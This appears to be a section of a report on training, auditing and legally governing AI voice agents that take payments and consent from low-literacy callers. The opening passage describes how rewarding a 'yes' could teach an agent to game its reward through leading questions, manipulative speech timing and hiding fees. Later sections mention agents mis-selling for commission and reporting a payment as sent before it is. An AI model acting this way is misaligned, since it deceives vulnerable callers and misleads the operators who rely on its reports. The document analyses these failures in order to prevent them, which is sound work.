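Suppose again that the agent gets the amount right 90% of the time and that callers always accept a correct reading. The agent has heard "five hundred" and can check it in three ways. The shares of wrong readings that callers let through (10%, 50% and 90%) are assumptions. For the open question, "agree" means the caller's answer matches what the agent heard. As before, the agent corrects every error a caller catches.

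| Question | Callers who agree, per 1,000 | Wrong payments per 1,000 | Average *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much should Halima get?" | 910 | 10 | 0.89 |
| "Did you say five hundred?" | 950 | 50 | 0.45 |
| "So that's five hundred, like you said, yes?" | 990 | 90 | 0.01 |

Rewarding agreement ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. The leading question scores highest because it gets 80 more people to accept a mistake than the open question does. If the company rewards the word "yes" itself, the open question scores even lower, because a good answer to it is a number.

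This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely. The agent could also find other ways to get a yes that are harder to spot in a script. It could say "decline" at a different speed from "accept", which affected people's choices in Leschanowsky and colleagues' experiments, or mention the fee only after the caller has agreed. Enrolment targets create the same problem, because the agent scores higher by explaining less.

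When a caller says yes, the separate layer should therefore allow the action, but the agent should not be rewarded for the yes alone. The reward should depend on what the caller wanted and what they understood.

### Simulated callers who can't read

An agent needs practice with callers who miss some mistakes. If simulated callers catch every error, the agent will learn to rely too much on read-backs. If they accept everything, it will learn that questions are pointless, as the extended threshold formula predicts. None of the training described above addresses this, so the rest of this section is a proposal.

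The difficult simulated caller suggested for testing agents, one who can't spell and accepts some wrong read-backs, could also help to train them. Real callers vary, so each simulated caller needs its own mix of behaviours. Some might say "yes, yes" only to show that they are listening, and others might repeat the agent's example as their own answer. The false-yes rate should also vary across the range that the drivers' experiment left plausible (16% to 62%).

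Simply telling a language model to "act like an illiterate villager" could easily produce a caricature who speaks in broken sentences and understands nothing. An agent trained on such callers may learn to treat a rural accent as a sign of stupidity, and then talk down to a market trader who can't read but adds up prices quickly.

To avoid this, the developer should set each simulated caller's behaviour independently of accent, sex, region and intelligence. Some callers with strong dialects should catch every mistake, and some who speak like newsreaders should miss them. The agent then has to respond to what the caller does, because accent doesn't predict behaviour. People from the intended group should also listen to the simulated calls and say which ones sound wrong or insulting.

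Even good simulations reflect their designers' guesses, so a team should reserve some recorded calls with real low-literacy users, with the users' permission, for testing only. If the agent does well with simulated callers but badly with real ones, the team should fix the simulation before training the agent further.

### Raters should listen

Companies also train models on people's ratings of conversations, and raters can read a transcript faster than they can listen to a call. But a rater can reread an amount that the caller heard only once. The transcript also doesn't show that a name was garbled, that the caller paused for four seconds before saying "yes", or that a husband was prompting in the background. A rater who reads the leading question above may rate it highly because it is short and friendly and the caller agreed.

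Latif and colleagues measured a similar loss with a model as the judge. When the model had to decide from a transcript whether speech was meant for the agent, the layer acted on 21.6% of side talk, compared with 7.9% when the same model heard the audio. Human raters might handle transcripts better than the model did, but they would also lack the information that transcripts leave out.

Raters should hear each call once, at phone quality and without a transcript, then say what the agent did and how much money moved. The team can compare the raters' answers with the tool records. A second group can check transcripts for false claims, which are easier to find in writing.

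Some of the listeners should be people who can't read, because literate listeners may not notice what would confuse someone who can't. An interviewer should ask the non-readers the rating questions aloud, since they can't fill in a written form. The interviewer shouldn't know which version of the agent each listener heard, and should avoid asking "Was that clear?"

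## Legal duties and audits of live calls

Someone has to check what an agent does on real calls, however carefully a team trains it. The law sets a minimum standard for those checks. Lawmakers wrote much of it with screens and paper in mind, but few of the rules forbid speech.

### India's data protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act will cover most of what a voice agent collects, including names, health details and recordings. Parliament passed it in 2023, but the duties that matter most to callers, which cover notice, consent, deletion and complaints, don't apply yet. They start on 13 May 2027, 18 months after 13 November 2025, according to the commencement dates in India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). Sharma still gave that date in September 2026 in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The sections that set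 up a Data Protection Board are already in force. According to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), companies have been able to register since November 2026 as consent managers, which are services where people can give, review and withdraw their consents in one place.

India's 2011 rules on sensitive data apply until May 2027. They require written consent, by letter, fax or email, before a company collects health or bank details. The government said later in 2011 that people could consent by any mode of electronic communication, so a recorded "yes" on the phone is probably enough.

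The new Act requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, with "a clear affirmative action". A spoken "yes" can meet that requirement, but silence can't. The Act doesn't require a signature or a written notice. The company must tell the user what data it wants and why, how to withdraw consent and how to complain. It must use plain language and offer the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak, isn't on the list, so a Bhojpuri speaker could get a lawful notice in Hindi that she only partly understands.

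The detailed rules are written for users with a screen. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by India's IT ministry (MeitY), require the notice to link to the company's website or app and describe "other means, if any" of withdrawing consent or complaining, so a phone line is optional. But the Act also requires that withdrawing consent be about as easy as giving it, and a company that took consent in a phone call would struggle to defend a withdrawal process that needs an app.

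The 30-second consent request in the earlier clinic example would not meet these rules because it leaves out how to complain to the Board, whom to contact with questions, and which other languages are available. Adding all that would make the script harder to follow, so it would be better to say the main terms aloud, play the rest to anyone who asks, and send the link by text.

The script also can't simply offer to delete the record, because the Rules require companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year after using them, even if the user closes her account. An honest agent would have to say, "The clinic will stop using your record now. The law says we must keep a copy for a year." Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* describes a proposal to enforce this requirement within 90 days of notifying the change, so it could take effect before the others.

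The Act lets the state use certain databases to provide benefits without consent. This could allow the health ministry to keep enrolling mothers in Kilkari from its registers, as long as it tells them. The government can also exempt start-ups from giving notice.

In October 2026, the government clarified the special consent procedures for children and for people with disabilities who have a guardian, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). The Act has no special procedures for adults who can't read, who don't need a guardian but do need a notice they can hear.

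In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and got consent. A "yes" in a database is weak proof that anyone explained anything, so companies have a good reason to record the exchange.

### Payment rules check who is paying

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) required banks and payment companies to authenticate most digital payments with two separate factors by 1 April 2026. At least one factor must be unique to the payment, unless the customer uses a physical card at the till. A PIN, passphrase, fingerprint or texted code can count as a factor, and a bank may let customers choose. Most of the industry uses texted codes, which are a poor choice for someone who can't open or read a text message.

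The directions define authentication as confirming the credentials of the customer who starts the payment. They don't require anyone to read back the amount or the payee, so a payment of the wrong amount with the right PIN follows the rules.

This affects who bears the loss, because a bank must compensate the customer in full only when the loss comes from a payment that broke the directions. The Reserve Bank could close this gap by requiring a read-back of the amount and payee on phone payments.

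### Telling callers that they are talking to AI

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, but *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) warns businesses not to assume that the delay covers Article 50.

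A second date, 2 December 2026, has caused some confusion. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives it as the start of a duty to mark AI-generated output, which is separate from telling a caller that the speaker is a machine. The marks are meant for software to detect, and a caller can't hear them.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the guidelines cover voice assistants and AI agents but exclude automation that only follows fixed rules. A touch-tone menu therefore doesn't have to disclose that it is automated, although some callers in the Bangalore banking experiment mistook a recording for a person.

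Providers also don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. This is a bad test for a first-time caller who has never heard of AI. According to the Act's introductory text, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it doesn't mention literacy. Any service for low-literacy users should always disclose that they are dealing with AI, even when this exception applies.

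In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the law on automated calls. A company generally needs a person's consent before an AI voice calls them. The voice must say at the start who is responsible for the call, but it doesn't have to say that it is an AI. The ruling doesn't cover calls that people make to the agent.

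Sales calls need written consent in the US, but the FCC has long accepted a key press or a voice recording as an electronic signature. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law on these calls. Some states have stricter disclosure rules. Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, requires people in licensed professions such as medicine to disclose their use of AI in high-risk interactions, aloud and at the start if the interaction is spoken.

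Kenya's law best accommodates people who can't read. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 accepts consent given by "a statement or by a clear affirmative action" and requires the company to prove that it obtained consent. Regulations from 2021 allow companies to explain the terms in a written notice, an oral statement, or an audio or video message. People can also complain to the regulator orally, and its staff must write the complaint down.

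| Law | Applies in December 2026 | Accepts speech for | Assumes writing or a screen for |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, data protection | Mostly from 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent | Links to a website or app, complaints to the Board |
| India, payment authentication | Yes | Passphrases | Texted codes, the usual choice |
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | AI disclosure | Nothing in the disclosure itself |
| US, automated calls | Yes | Saying who is calling, most consent | Consent to sales calls, though a recording may count |
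| Kenya, data protection | Yes | Notice, consent and complaints | The regulator's own records |

An agent could comply with all of these laws and still send money to the wrong Halima. None of them requires a company to measure how often that happens, so a careful operator has to do more than they require.

### Auditing one call

If the operator of a payment line wants to know how often its agent acts without valid permission, it should sample at random from all calls, including those where the caller hung up or the agent refused to act. Sampling only completed payments would miss people who couldn't make themselves understood.

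The auditor listens to the recording first and writes down the amount, the payee and what the agent said it did. They open the action log and the bank's ledger only afterwards, because someone who has already read "500" in the log is more likely to hear "five hundred" in the recording.

Next, the auditor checks that each required step happened in the right order. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that phone American insurers to check what a patient's policy covers. To tell whether the agent verified the patient's identity before discussing coverage, an auditor has to find the exact turns in which the agent asked for a date of birth and the other side confirmed it, because a "success" label for the whole call doesn't show the order of the steps.

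*All Required, In Order* (2026) scores health calls on whether every required phase passed and whether each phase began only after the phases it depends on had finished. It also separates information that came up in the call from information that one side asked for and the other then gave. This matters for payments, because a caller who mentions "fifteen hundred" early in the call hasn't confirmed anything.

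For a payment, the checks could look like this:

| Step | Passes if | Looks fine but fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | The caller heard it before giving any details | The caller was talking over it |
| Read-back | The spoken amount and payee match the payment request | The agent spoke the right amount but sent another |
| Confirmation | The caller clearly agreed after hearing both | "Yes, yes" in the middle of the read-back |
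| Payment | It started after the caller had finished answering | The caller was still correcting the amount |
| Report | The agent said what the bank had returned | The agent said "sent" while the bank was still processing |

Software can screen every call, but it makes mistakes, so people should listen to a random sample of the calls it passed as well as those it flagged.

### Calling users back

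A recording can't show what a caller thought she was agreeing to, so someone has to ask her.

An interviewer who doesn't work for the company could ring a random sample of callers within a day or two of their calls. The questions should be open, such as "What did you ask the phone line to do?" and "How much did Halima get?" The interviewer shouldn't say the amount first, because the caller might just agree and someone else may be listening. For a stored health record, the interviewer could also ask "Who can see it?" the next day and again a month later, since people forget.

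Follow-up calls like these can look like fraud, so the agent should mention during the original call that someone may call later and will never ask for a PIN. If the user did not want the payment, the interviewer needs a way to get it reversed immediately, not just a way to record the problem.

Not everyone will answer. Suppose the company tries to reach 300 people, reaches 180, and finds that 162 of them know how much they sent. That is 90% of those reached, but the share among all 300 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on the other 120. People who share a phone or have stopped trusting the service may be the hardest to reach, so the company should publish the response rate next to the result.

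Figures from live services often don't show whether users understood what they were told. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that an AI agent called 11,000 American patients to tell them their mammogram was normal. It connected with 5,019 of them and completed the conversation with 2,734, about a quarter of those it called. Average satisfaction was above 9 out of 10, but a high rating doesn't show that a patient understood when to have her next scan. A few call-back questions would have been more informative.

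### Sending in test callers

An auditor reviewing a real call has to work out what the caller wanted. A trained test caller has a known goal, so any difference between the goal and the result is an error. Researchers have long used mystery shoppers this way to check banks and insurers.

In *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer sent trained people to ask for loans and savings accounts as low-income customers in Ghana, Mexico and Peru. Staff volunteered less than a third of the total cost and almost never offered the cheapest product. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar ran a similar test of life-insurance agents in India. The agents recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions and went along with customers' mistaken beliefs.

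A voice agent rewarded for sales could easily learn the same habits. Some test callers should therefore never ask about fees, and others should start with a false belief, such as thinking they are approving a single payment when they are approving weekly payments. The audit then records whether the agent corrects them.

Several of the test callers should be people who can't read, using basic phones on ordinary SIM cards, with a television or relatives in the background. Trainers can teach them the scenarios aloud. These callers will probably catch more mistakes than ordinary callers because they know it is a test and the money isn't theirs. Their calls are therefore better for testing the agent than for estimating the false-yes rate.

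### Complaints and reversals as evidence

A company should count every complaint, every request to reverse a payment and how many of those requests it granted. These counts are easy to collect, and a sudden rise can reveal a fault before the next audit. However, they don't reliably measure how common mistakes are, because callers don't report mistakes they never notice.

Call-backs can show how many mistakes go unreported. If they suggest that about 100 of 10,000 payments were wrong, and only eight people complained, more than nine in ten mistakes went unreported. A fall in complaints is good news only if the error rate found by call-backs also falls, since the complaints line may just have become harder to use.

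### How many calls to check

Suppose auditors check 300 random calls and find no serious failure, such as an unwanted payment. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the failure rate *p* at which a clean sample of *n* calls would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 calls, *p* is 0.99%, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 clean calls. Dividing 3 by the number of clean calls approximates the limit.

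One failure in 300 calls raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every failure. If they miss one in five, the limit from 300 calls with no detected failures is closer to 1.25%.

Repeat callers also weaken the evidence. Some callers let through far more errors than others, as was the case among the Indian drivers, so 300 calls from 100 people provide less information than 300 calls from 300 people. It is safer to sample callers first and then take one call from each.

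Under a 0.1% limit on serious mistakes, a line that handles 10,000 payments a day could still make ten of them. Checking 3,000 calls at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. A national bank can afford this, but it is hard for a small clinic, which could share auditors with other clinics that use the same agent.

Auditors should also listen to suspicious calls, such as those with a long pause before "yes" or a later reversal. Reviewing these calls is the quickest way to find faults, but auditors must not add them to the random sample, because that would distort the estimated rate.

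### Which callers the agent fails

A clean overall result can hide a group that the agent serves badly. If the 300 calls are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has only 30, and 30 clean calls leave the upper limit on its failure rate at 9.5%. Each group needs its own 300 clean calls to bring that limit down to about 1%.

Auditing every combination of groups is unworkable. Five languages, two genders, readers and non-readers, and shared and unshared phones make 40 combinations, which would need 12,000 calls. It is more practical to report each characteristic separately and sample extra calls from one or two combinations that look risky, such as women who can't read and share a phone. Auditors must then give those extra calls less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

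The company usually won't know who can read. The interviewer can find out during the call-back by asking, "When you get a text message, do you read it yourself or does someone read it to you?" The interviewer can also ask, "Who else answers this phone?" to learn whether the phone is shared. The answers should go to the auditors, not the agent, because models gave worse responses to users who appeared less educated.

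Researchers already break down speech-recognition errors in this way. *Voice of India* (2026) tests recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 languages, from 36,691 speakers in 139 regional clusters. It found disparities between districts and also examines errors by gender, device type, audio quality and speaking rate. It doesn't count different spellings of the same word as errors. The test data is private, which makes it harder for companies to train on the answers.

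*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) describes an earlier Hindi test set with 132 speakers from 83 districts. That is an average of fewer than two per district, too few to tell whether errors come from a difficult dialect or from one person's unclear speech. The new Vaani set covers 102 districts and has three independent transcripts of each recording, which helps because people also disagree about what they heard. *A study on the impact of region specific data* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when a recogniser trained on speech from one district is used on speech from another. A bank that tests its agent only near its head office could miss this problem.

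None of these breakdowns is by literacy, so an operator can't use them to estimate error rates for low-literacy users. They also measure errors across all words, whereas a payment service should count wrong amounts and payees. If a recogniser gets only the word "fifteen" wrong, its error rate is low but the service still sends the wrong sum.

### Who can hear the recordings

The audit requires recordings, and a caller may need one to prove that she said "fifteen hundred". But a recording can reveal an illness, a debt or a husband talking in the background. Naidu warns that companies could use voice profiles for surveillance or targeted advertising, and that leaked voice data could expose someone's biometrics. Such a leak would be hard to remedy because a customer can't change her voice as she would a stolen PIN.

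India's new Rules will limit how far a company can reduce this risk by deleting recordings, because they appear to require companies to keep personal data, including audio, for at least a year. The Rules also let authorised officials demand data for certain government purposes. Companies must log who opens personal data, so it should at least be possible to find out who inside the company listened.

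The Act entitles the caller to a summary of her personal data but not to a copy of the audio, so the bank could hold the only proof of its own mistake. The bank should let callers replay the read-back and their answer by phone, after checking their identity, and should give the same clip to whoever handles the complaint.

Recording every payment call seems justified because the useful part, the read-back and the answer, is short. The bank can store that part as a separate clip and let only a few people hear the rest.

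Health calls are harder to audit. A clinic could record the consent exchange and, with permission, a random 5% of the medical conversations, or 3,000 of 60,000 calls. But a woman who gets dangerous advice on one of the other 57,000 calls would have no proof. The clinic can reduce this problem by storing a transcript of only the agent's side of every call. The transcript may still hint at her condition, but it reveals less than her own account would, and it shows whether the advice was wrong.

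### Complaining without reading

Under India's Act, a user must complain to the company before going to the Data Protection Board. The Rules give the company up to 90 days to respond. The Board is meant to work as a "digital office" that handles complaints digitally from the start. Appeals must also be filed digitally, with a fee payable through UPI or another approved digital system. The Board could open a phone line but isn't required to.

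Users also have a duty not to make a "false or frivolous" complaint, and breaching it carries a penalty of up to ₹10,000. For a villager who earns ₹100–200 a day, that is 50 to 100 days' pay. Someone who isn't sure what the agent said may decide that complaining is too risky, especially without access to the recording.

Companies can make their own part of the process much easier. The agent should recognise "You sent the wrong amount" as a complaint, even if the caller never uses that word, and pass it to a member of staff. Staff should be able to find the case from the caller's phone number, because a long reference number is useless to someone who can't write it down. They should then ring the caller with the outcome instead of sending a letter.

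Ninety days is also far too long to wait when money has gone to the wrong person. India's 1930 helpline takes reports of financial cyber fraud by phone, which is the right model for urgent cases, but an agent's mistake isn't fraud. A payment company should therefore accept spoken reports of wrong payments at any hour, immediately ask the receiving bank to hold the money, and then investigate who was at fault.
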